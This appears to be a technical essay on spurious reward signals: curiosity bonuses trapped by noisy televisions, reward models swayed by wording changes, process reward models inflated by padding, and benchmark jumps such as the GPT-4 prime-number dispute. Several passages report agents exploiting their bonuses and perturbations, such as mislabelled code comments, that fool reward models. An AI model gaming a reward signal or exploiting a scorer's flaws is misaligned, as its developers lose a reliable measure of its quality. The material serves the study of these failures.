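Noise is randomness in the world, and no amount of data removes it. Bias comes from a network that can't represent the true pattern. Variance comes from having seen too few examples and shrinks with experience, so it is the part a curious agent should look for. Researchers call irreducible uncertainty aleatoric and reducible uncertainty epistemic.

Suppose a room always shows the number 1, while a screen shows 1 or −1 with equal probability. For each, the predictor starts at 0 and then predicts the average of the numbers shown there so far, counting the initial 0 as one observation. If the reward is the squared prediction error, then on visit k it is 1/k² for the room and averages 1 + (k − 1)/k² for the screen.

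| Visit | Room's bonus | Screen's average bonus | Reducible part of the screen's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Total over 100 visits | 1.63 | 103.55 | 3.55 |

The best possible guess for the screen is 0, which is still wrong by 1 every time. The small reducible part of the error comes from the predictor fitting chance runs of 1 or −1.

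The reference variable here is how much the agent can still learn from a place. Unlike the changes at the numeral 10 or a time limit, the screen's changes really happen, as does the fading light that disturbs a traffic camera, but they don't help the agent predict the next picture. The excess bonus comes back on every visit, so there is no single boundary to smooth over or compare with a placebo.

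### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues built the thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it. With the curiosity bonus, agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs.

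They had tried simplifying the images before predicting them, using either a fixed random network or a network trained to keep whatever reveals the agent's last action. The trained network should ignore a television that changes by itself, but it doesn't help when the agent holds the remote control, because the picture then reveals which button the agent pressed.

Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed such traps in their games, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues found one in *Bank Heist*, an Atari game in which a getaway car drives through mazes to rob banks. Each time the car leaves a maze and returns, the banks reappear in random places. The curiosity-driven agent kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite whose explosions it also couldn't predict.

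Rewarding agents for seeing rare images instead of unpredictable ones doesn't solve the problem if the screen can keep showing new ones. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents an action that replaced the game image with a random photograph, and this also trapped agents that used random network distillation (RND), a popular novelty bonus.

### Subtracting noise and rewarding disagreement

Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the predictor a second output, which estimates how variable the next observation will be. The bonus is the squared error minus this estimated variance, multiplied by a weight. In small gridworlds, a noisy television barely affected the agents. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, the agents did better than every alternative when the random photographs were available, but worse than RND without them.

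The subtraction assumes that the variance estimate contains only noise. In its basic form, training minimises

squared error ÷ estimated variance + log(estimated variance)

For a given average error, this loss is smallest when the estimated variance equals that error, whatever its cause. A pattern the network hasn't learned yet therefore looks like noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not cleanly separate noise from unlearned patterns, and that its estimates may become less reliable in unfamiliar situations.

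*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) trains five predictors on different random samples of the agent's experience and rewards the agent for the variance among their predictions. In the example above, all five would come to predict 1 in the room and about 0 at the screen. The predictions at the screen would still be wrong, but they would match, so the bonus would fade. This requires enough visits for every predictor to learn the average, and predictors different enough that their predictions vary in new places. In a maze with a television, agents with this bonus did better than agents rewarded for prediction error.

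### Rewarding the fall in error

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. The simplest version trains the predictor on an observation and rewards the fall in its error on that same observation. This can still reward noise, because the predictor can reduce that error just by memorising part of a random picture. Suppose the predictor guesses 0, the screen shows 1, and training moves the guess to 0.5. The squared error on that picture falls from 1 to 0.25, but the expected error on the next picture rises from 1 to 1.25.

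Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which Hou, An and Du (2025) introduced in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoids this by measuring errors before training on the observations concerned. It works as follows:

1. The predictor guesses the next observation, and the method records the logarithm of its mean squared error, ε.
2. A short queue stores the most recent errors, 100 of them in the maze experiments.
3. At regular intervals, the predictor trains on past observations. A second network, the error model g, trains on the queue, which holds errors from before the predictor's update.
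4. The agent's bonus is g(observation, action) − ε.

The error model estimates the error the previous version of the predictor would have made. The bonus averages zero at a random screen, where the old and new versions do equally badly, and is positive in a learnable room, where the new version does better. Because ε is a logarithm, halving the error always gives a bonus of 0.69, whether the error falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.001 to 0.0005. An agent could therefore get as large a bonus for slightly improving a nearly perfect prediction as for learning something substantial.

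Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, which measures how far new data shift beliefs about the predictor's parameters. They call the bonus a monotone indicator of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't show that the bonus rises with the gain. If the multiple is 1, for example, observations with gains of 1 and 2 could have bonuses of 5 and 2. The proof also assumes independent Gaussian noise, and they say the case without it is difficult to analyse.

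The experiments are better evidence. In one, an image of a handwritten 0 always led to the same image, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus reached zero for both after about 150 steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps and gave a larger bonus for the random digits in the meantime.

Hou and colleagues tested agents in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, under three conditions: without noise, with a wall of random pixels, and with an action that showed random photographs. LPM agents visited 1,348 places on average across the three conditions, 95 more than agents using the next-best method. Their lead came from the noisy conditions. Without noise, agents rewarded for distance from earlier states visited 1,276 places, while LPM agents visited about 1,269, as calculated from the published averages.

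A third test used a car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and showed random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 combinations of position and speed the agents visited.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from earlier states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
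| Error in features tied to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but three of these methods explored more than LPM without noise. LPM's 6-point lead over disagreement could be due to chance, because each figure comes from five runs and LPM's standard deviation with noise was 14.6 points.

On Atari games with a similar photograph action, LPM's score fell by 3.9 percent in *Space Invaders* and rose by 0.3 percent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. LPM also earned points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. LPM's bonus had been fading in that game but rose sharply when the agent entered an unseen area, so the method hadn't made the agent indifferent to change.

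### Successors in 2026

Bhaskara and Wang (2026) return to subtraction in *Curiosity-Critic*, but train a separate network, the critic, to predict the error that will remain after learning. The bonus is the current error minus the critic's prediction. They tested it on a grid where half the cells always showed the same 200 black or white pixels and the other half showed new random pixels on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the predictor's error on the learnable half.

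| Bonus | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error on the same observation | 2.94 |
| None, random movement | 2.35 |
| RND, based on position | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's prediction | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

Rewarding the agent for the fall in error on the same observation did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the high variance of an estimate from one observation, and memorised noise probably contributed. Their critic came within 5 percent of the true noise level by step 400. It learned quickly because it only had to learn how hard each cell was to predict, not what the cell would show. But this was an easy case, with a fixed border between pure noise and perfectly predictable pictures, and they haven't yet tested the method in larger environments.

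Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, argue that falling error is an unreliable sign of learning. A network's error can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, and a bonus based on the drop is zero during the plateau. They base their bonus on the network's parameters instead. Each observation pushes every parameter in some direction, and a parameter's momentum is a running average of its recent pushes. The bonus is large when an observation pushes strongly on parameters with large momentum. Random pictures push in inconsistent directions that mostly cancel out, so they build little momentum.

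Blad and colleagues tested the new bonus in chains of rooms where the agent sees only what is in front of it. Turning around reveals things the predictor couldn't have predicted, so turning works like a natural noisy television. With six rooms, an agent rewarded for prediction error spent much of its time turning and did hardly better than one with no bonus, while an agent with the new bonus still solved the task. They didn't run LPM for comparison, and they acknowledge that their experiments don't test the case of a long plateau.

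### Bonuses that can't change the best policy

Another approach accepts that the bonus will sometimes be wrong and limits the damage. It gives each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and pays for the change in potential:

bonus = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a bonus never changes which policy is best. Suppose φ is 10 at the television and 0 elsewhere, and the discount γ is 0.99. Walking up to the television earns a bonus of 9.9, and each further step in front of it earns 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. If the agent stays there forever, the discounted sum of those later bonuses is −9.9, so the total is zero. Over an endless run, every route from the same starting state earns the same total discounted bonus, so only the task reward affects which route is best.

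Most curiosity bonuses don't have this form, as *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. They depend on what the agent has already learned as well as on where it is. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to such bonuses and developed a way to convert them. In two gridworlds, the converted bonus kept agents from settling on inferior policies. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the evidence for this line of work still comes from gridworlds with sparse rewards.

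Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object in *BAMDP Shaping* that this conversion cancels the bonuses at the end of each episode, even though what the agent learned is still valuable. They propose potentials that depend on the whole training history, never fall and have an upper limit. One example is the predictor's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples, which watching static can't raise indefinitely. Once such a potential has almost stopped rising, it can have little influence on which policy is best.

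The idea was tested on a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Rewarding distance from the bottom taught the car to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential removed this incentive but didn't help the car learn. Using the greatest distance reached so far instead did help, probably because the car no longer lost reward each time it rolled back.

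The guarantee covers only the best policy, not how long an agent takes to find it, so the agent could still waste much of its training in front of the television. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives a valid conversion that sets every bonus to zero, which preserves the best policy but doesn't help the agent explore.

### Rare events that matter

The same repairs can make an agent stop seeking out a rare event. Suppose a door in a corridor opens on 1 visit in 100, and the predictor has learned this probability. The squared error is 0.9801 when the door opens and 0.0001 when it stays shut, and the variance is 0.0099. Subtracting the variance leaves a bonus of 0.9702 when the door opens and −0.0098 when it doesn't, so the average bonus per visit is exactly zero.

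LPM's bonus also averages zero once the predictor stops improving, but it penalizes the agent when the door opens. The log error is then far above what the error model predicts, so the bonus is about −9.1, compared with +0.09 on an ordinary visit. Disagreement gives no extra reward when the door opens, because it compares the predictions with each other and not with what happened.

This is right if the door opens at random and nothing depends on it. But if a faint sound always comes first and the predictor hasn't learned to use it, the door is predictable, and these methods still treat it like the random screen. Bhaskara and Wang say that their critic's estimate also absorbs error that the current network can't reduce, and they consider this an efficient use of a limited network. Blad and colleagues' method postpones observations that look like noise until the network has developed further,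 but that development may never happen if the event is too rare to leave a lasting trace in the momentum.

Even purely random events can matter to the task. In *Bank Heist*, the reappearing banks sometimes landed on top of the car, so the agent caught in the trap scored well. With noise subtraction, the agent explored more of the maze but scored poorly. A developer who knows that an event matters can include it in the task reward, and a potential-based bonus will then not change the best policy. But the agent still has to encounter the event before it can learn from that reward, and a curiosity bonus that averages zero gives the agent no reason to wait for it.

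## Reward models that change their score when only the wording changes

A curiosity bonus can reward an agent for changes that teach it nothing. Similarly, a reward model, the network that scores a language model's answers during training, may raise or lower its score because of a change in wording that makes the answer neither better nor worse. The reference variable here is the quality of the answer.

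### What the pairwise loss leaves open

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each one a consistent mark. Developers therefore often collect pairs, with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂ to the same prompt x. The reward model r gives each answer a number, and training minimises

pairwise loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d) converts the difference between the scores, d, into the probability that the first answer is preferred. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88 percent and the loss is 0.13.

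Only the difference within a pair counts. Suppose the training data contain a pair of answers and also a paraphrase of the same pair.

| Wording | Good answer | Bad answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The loss is equally low for both rows, even though the good answer loses 4 points when reworded and then scores below the original bad answer. If the data contain no paraphrases, the loss doesn't constrain the scores of paraphrases at all. Any agreement between the scores of two phrasings then has to come from the network's general tendency to treat similar texts alike.

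Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that changing even one token produces a sequence the reward model has probably never seen. The model can also mistakenly learn to reward length, because if people preferred the longer answer in 60 percent of training pairs, giving some credit for length can lower its loss.

### Twenty-eight ways to change a question

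*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem by altering the items of RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers. Nine of its 28 transformations apply fixed templates, for example by adding quotation marks. Ten imitate everyday noise, such as typos and paraphrases. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety.

They tested ten of the highest-ranked models on RewardBench in December 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Seven give each answer a score, and three are language models that name the better answer. For three of the ten models, the table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before and after each change. Guessing would give 50 percent. The figures before the change vary because not every transformation applies to every item.

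| Transformation | Skywork-Reward, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap letters for identical-looking ones | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Paraphrase prompt and answers | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Shorten code without changing its function | 93 → 91 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 96 |
| Delete a random word | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 92 → 90 |
| Swap the answer formats in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
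| Label good code "bad" and bad code "good" | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| Append the other answer's code | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 99 → 49 |

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model reversed its preference after only a few words changed. RewardBench's mathematics items help to explain such reversals. In one, the right answer is an angle of 76° in a LaTeX box, and the wrong answer is 90° under the heading "# Answer". Every mathematics item uses the same two formats for right and wrong answers, so a model can do well by preferring boxes. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's preference must have flipped on at least a fifth of the items.

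Only some of the transformations preserve meaning. Replacing a Latin "e" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter changes the tokens but not what a human reads, and shortening a program's variable names doesn't change what the program does. Other transformations preserve only the ranking of the two answers. Typos make both answers worse, so lower scores may be correct, and only a reversed preference is spurious. Wu and colleagues therefore mainly compare rankings instead of scores.

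A few transformations are harder to classify. One puts the better answer into the prompt and tells the model to ignore it, so an answer that repeats that text might look like a failure to follow instructions. In another, Wu and colleagues appended each program to the other, so both answers contained the same code in a different order. The correct ranking depends on the fact that nothing after the first program's final `return` runs. A model that ranks the answers incorrectly has failed to detect a decisive difference, which is almost the opposite of overreacting to wording.

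Code comments that labelled the better program's lines "bad" and the worse program's lines "good" reduced the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 96 to 10 percent. When the comments labelled both programs "bad", accuracy was still 90 percent, so the model was responding to what the labels said and not just to the added text.

Accuracy can also rise for spurious reasons. One 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent when Wu and colleagues added empty phrases such as "and true is true". In other cases, accuracy barely moved but the scores changed a lot, which matters because training often uses the scores themselves. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so it would cancel a shift shared by a whole group of answers, but not one that depends on how each answer is phrased.

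### Penalising the gap between paraphrases

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to train the reward model to give an answer y and its paraphrase y′ similar scores. They start from data in which each answer has a human score s, so their basic loss is a squared error instead of the pairwise loss. They add a penalty with weight α:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

A simpler alternative is to treat the paraphrase as another training example with the same human score:

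loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)²

Both losses are zero when both scores equal s, but they trade off errors in the two scores differently when the model can't match s on both. Suppose s is 4 and α is 10, the value used in the main experiments.

| Scores for answer and paraphrase | Loss with the penalty | Loss with the extra example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 2 |

The penalty favors a model that makes the same mistake twice over one that is right once and wrong once. The results show a similar tradeoff. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly by a model trained without the penalty and one trained with it.

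| RewardBench category | Original items | Transformed items |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 |

On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences, the accuracy drop caused by the transformations shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but more than half of this improvement came from lower accuracy on the original items. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the transformed items is a better measure of quality, because models can do well on the original items by overfitting. By that measure, the penalty helped in three categories and hurt in safety, which the training data didn't specifically cover.

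The improvement extended well beyond paraphrases. The drop from paraphrasing on Chat Hard hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the average drop from the other transformations shrank from 17.1 to 8.9.

The reward model trained with the penalty was also more useful for choosing answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. Another language model judged the picks and preferred those of the penalty-trained model in up to 59 percent of comparisons. It still usually preferred them when the two answers were almost the same length, so a bias towards long answers doesn't explain the result.

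### Pairs that should differ and pairs that should tie

Consistency training trains a reward model to ignore certain differences between answers, and Crome, a method developed at Google DeepMind, adds examples of differences it should notice (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*). A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

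For the examples that should tie, Crome takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so differences in length, tone or format shouldn't earn credit. With d as the difference between the two scores, the loss for these pairs is

tie loss = −½ × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The loss for a tie label is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The method doesn't require anyone to list the superficial features in advance. But two irrelevant answers aren't always equally bad. One might contain dangerous instructions, and a tie label would then train the reward model to score it the same as a harmless one.

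Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 judging both answers together, Crome scored 87.8 percent on RewardBench, RRM 82.5 and ordinary training 81.2. Crome's largest gain over RRM was in safety, from 74.7 to 87.1 percent.

Crome was also the most accurate on 21 of the 23 reWordBench transformations reproduced in its paper. Its accuracy still fell by 19.8 percent of its original level, compared with 21.5 percent for RRM, so much of its lead on transformed items came from its higher accuracy on the original items. The tie examples did help, because every version trained with some type of tie example was more robust than one trained only on better and worse answers.

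### Where one step ends and the next begins

Some reward models, called process reward models, score a solution step by step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which software inserts a marker after each step and the model produces a score at each marker from the text so far. Most systems place the markers at line breaks or another fixed symbol. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) says the field has no principled way to decide where a thought begins and ends, and that models sometimes penalise valid steps because the text was split at an awkward place.

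The effect of a cut depends on how the step scores are combined into one. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists the minimum, the average and the last score as common choices. Suppose a process reward model would give 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 at four possible cuts in a correct solution, and the cut that scores 0.4 falls in the middle of an equation.

| Cuts | Minimum | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
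| Without the one in the equation | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The solution is the same in both rows, so the changes in the minimum and the average are spurious. Reinforcement learning may instead sum the step rewards, as in Pan and colleagues' formal definition. Four steps worth 0.8 each then total 3.2, while the same text split into eight steps could total 6.4. Similarly, always-positive rewards let an imitating agent collect more reward by walking in a loop.

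Two experiments from 2025 varied the cuts directly. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, a process reward model chose among possible continuations at each cut.

| Cut in mathematics | Average number of steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| At paragraph breaks | 7.2 | 79.9% |
| Every 128 tokens | 4.9 | 77.2% |
| Every 64 tokens | 9.3 | 73.0% |

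The paper calls the method reasonably robust to how the text is cut, although a loss of 7 points is substantial. The number of choices varies along with their position, which makes the cause harder to isolate. But accuracy was highest at the intermediate number of steps, so a simple benefit from more or fewer choices can't explain the pattern. Cutting through sentences and equations probably caused some of the loss.

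In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found much smaller effects when they scored finished solutions. They used two existing process reward models, Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM, to pick the solution with the highest minimum step score out of 64. Moving the step boundaries from line breaks to five random positions lowered accuracy from 86.5 to 86.2 percent for Math-Shepherd and from 88.7 to 87.7 percent for ER-PRM. Bad boundaries may do less harm here because the same rule divides all 64 solutions and because picking a different correct solution leaves accuracy unchanged, whereas in guided writing one bad choice affects everything that follows.

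Liu, Lu and colleagues propose cutting the text where the language model was least confident about its next token, on the theory that this is where it makes its real decisions. In their mathematics data, only 2.7 percent of such tokens were line breaks. Of the two mathematics models they trained themselves, one did slightly better at the low-confidence positions than at random ones and the other did 1.1 points worse, so their results don't show that scoring at low-confidence positions is better.

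Scoring every token avoids cutting the text into segments but creates new breaks in the scores. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) shows a token-level reward model giving high scores to some parts of a word and not to others. Its alternative is to score longer segments that form meaningful units.

A language model in training also controls some of the divisions between steps in its answers, because it writes the symbols that separate them. In *ExpRL* (2026), training with process rewards left many answers with one separator or none, so a reward model meant to score many steps scored the whole answer at once. The paper attributes the loss of separators mainly to a length limit, because it didn't occur in a run without the limit.

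### Padding, reordering and missed errors

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, changed the steps themselves. They added redundant restatements, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserted phrases such as "clearly". If a solution has k steps with an average score of a, and someone adds m restatements with an average score of b, the overall average changes by

m ÷ (k + m) × (b − a)

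For example, adding two restatements that each score 0.95 to four steps that average 0.70 raises the solution's score to 0.78. The table shows the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10 percent. The last column gives the correlation between the original scores and whether the solutions were correct.

| Process reward model | Restatements | Reordering | Confident phrases | Correlation |
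|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% | 0.43 |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0.10 |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% | 0.40 |

Reordering is the least clean of these tests, because human reviewers judged 11.3 percent of the reordered solutions they checked to be invalid. Shihab and colleagues removed those, but the reviewers checked only 500 altered solutions in total, so other invalid ones may remain.

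RLHFlow looks the most robust, but its scores correlate least with correctness. A model that gave every solution the same score would pass all three tests perfectly and be useless. Shihab and colleagues created half of their solutions by planting one plausible error in the middle, and even the best model's scores explain only about 19 percent of the variation in correctness.

Averaging the step scores may be partly responsible. If nine steps score 0.9 and a tenth with a fatal error scores 0.1, the average is 0.82, which is higher than for a flawless solution whose steps all score 0.8. Using the lowest step score instead would reflect the error, and restatements can't raise that score, but a single awkward break between steps could then give a good solution a low score.

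Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found the Qwen model much steadier. Rephrasing a solution or changing its wordiness usually moved its score by less than 0.1. They used the minimum step score for this model, which probably explains much of the difference from Shihab and colleagues' result. The two studies also use different thresholds, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.56 counts as inflation for Shihab and colleagues but as a small change in *Reward Under Attack*.

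The same models reacted inconsistently to changes that should have lowered their scores. When Tiwari and colleagues kept a solution but replaced the question, the Skywork model's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's hardly moved. Qwen's developers trained it to find the first wrong step, and a sound solution to another problem may not contain one. When the researchers inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen gave some solutions the lowest possible score but hardly changed its scores for many others. Skywork's penalties were weaker overall.

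Of the 2026 tests, these come closest to measuring how current reward models perform, but they cover only open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger or newer models might do better on both kinds of change.

Invariance training can make a reward model miss more errors. Suppose an automatic paraphrase of a correct answer drops the word "not", so the original deserves a 4 and the paraphrase a 1. Wu and colleagues' penalty is 10 × 3², or 90, if the model gives the correct scores, and zero if it gives both answers a 4. The model therefore learns to overlook the missing word. Wu and colleagues instructed their paraphraser to preserve the meaning exactly, but checked only a small number of its outputs by hand. Srivastava and colleagues consider accidental changes in content the central problem with paraphrase training.

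The lower accuracy on the original Chat Hard items may be a sign of this. Most of the decline also appeared when Wu and colleagues used the paraphrases as extra examples without the penalty: accuracy fell from 70.6 to 67.5 percent. The paraphrases themselves are therefore a likely cause, though the model may also have lost some shortcuts that happened to work on the original items.

Crome's deliberately worsened answers should counteract the effect, because they teach the model that a small change can be decisive. Crome beat ordinary training on Chat Hard in all six combinations of base model and training method, but RRM, which has no such examples, beat Crome in three of them.

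## Monitors and metrics that report jumps

Benchmarks and monitors score whole models rather than single answers, as a reward model does. A benchmark compares one model with another, and a monitor compares a model in use with its own past. Either can report a jump when the model has barely changed, because the scoring formula has a threshold, someone changed the test, or a long series of checks eventually produces an odd result by chance.

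### Twenty tokens out of twenty

Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, and a metric called exact match gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

score = p²⁰

Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the score from 0.12 to 0.82. An increase of 0.01 in p adds less than 0.0003 to the score when p starts at 0.70, but 0.15 when it starts at 0.98. If the reference variable is accuracy per token, that last step changes the score about 15 times as much as the average step of 0.01 between 0 and 1.

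This matters for a well-known claim about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody can predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. If many abilities arrive this way, developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from the metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, accuracy and exact match jump because they are not smooth, while the underlying loss and token probabilities follow a predictable power law. The table below shows this effect for a hypothetical family of models whose loss per token, −ln p, halves with every tenfold increase in size.

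| Relative size | Loss per token | Each token right | All 20 tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

On a test with 100 questions, the first two models would very probably score zero, so the last column would look flat and then rise sharply. A longer test would reveal some of the hidden progress, because the second model gets about three answers in 10,000 right. A developer who knew the formula and had measured the loss of the first four models could also extend the trend and predict 37 percent for the fifth.

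Multiple-choice grading has a threshold too. If a model's probability for the correct one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its grade on that question goes from 0 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade.

### Jumps that survive a smooth metric

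Despite this argument, exact match can still be the right metric. A program that is 95 percent right may not run, so someone who needs working programs should take the whole answer as the reference variable, and the steep rise is then real. It is also debatable whether going from 0.90 to 0.99 in per-token accuracy is a small change, because it cuts the error rate from one token in 10 to one in 100.

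Smooth metrics can mislead as well. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can get that digit right without being able to multiply. A metric that gives credit for each digit would then show gradual progress in multiplication before the model had made any.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this debate, concludes that continuous metrics remove some jumps but not all. Some remaining jumps appear in the model's internal mechanisms, which can reorganise during training. Others appear when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. The scores may then fall into two groups, with some runs learning the task and others failing.

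Suppose a run scores 0.9 if it learns the task and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the chance of learning it is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five increasing model sizes. The average score rises evenly from 0.18 to 0.82. But large models are expensive to train, so a developer may train only one at each size. The developer then has a 57 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0.1 to 0.9, at a size that depends partly on luck, and a 41 percent chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

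The jump is real for the models the developer trained, since one can do the task and the next smaller one can't. It is spurious only as evidence that the ability requires a certain size. The average is misleading in the opposite way, because it passes smoothly through 0.5 even though no model scores near that.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

A similar dispute arose over models already in use. In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first version of the paper tested the models by asking whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6 percent of the time in March and 2.4 percent in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

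Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so a test using only primes made this change in guessing look like a collapse in accuracy. GPT-3.5's guesses had shifted in the opposite direction.

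Chen and colleagues then added 500 random composites to their test. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The table shows primes and composites separately, using the breakdown in the revised paper. The last row is a final-digit rule that labels a number "composite" if it is even or ends in 5, and "prime" otherwise.

| Version | Primes right | Composites right | All right |
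|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |
| Last-digit rule | 100% | 67% | 84% |

GPT-4's March score is almost exactly the score the last-digit rule would give. About 67 percent of composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, and also checking for multiples of 3 would have raised that to about 82 percent. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who noticed that the March version often listed possible divisors and then gave an answer without trying them. It also explains why their composites were so much harder, since about 95 percent of random composites in this range have a factor below 30 and none of theirs did.

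The balanced test still shows a real change. The prompt told the models to think step by step, which raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 percent in March. In June the instruction made no difference because the model skipped the reasoning. Its average response fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

A second task in the revised paper shows the loss more clearly. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 percent in March to 35.2 percent in June. Always answering "one" would have scored about 33 percent, so the June version did barely better than a constant guess, while no constant guess could explain the March score.

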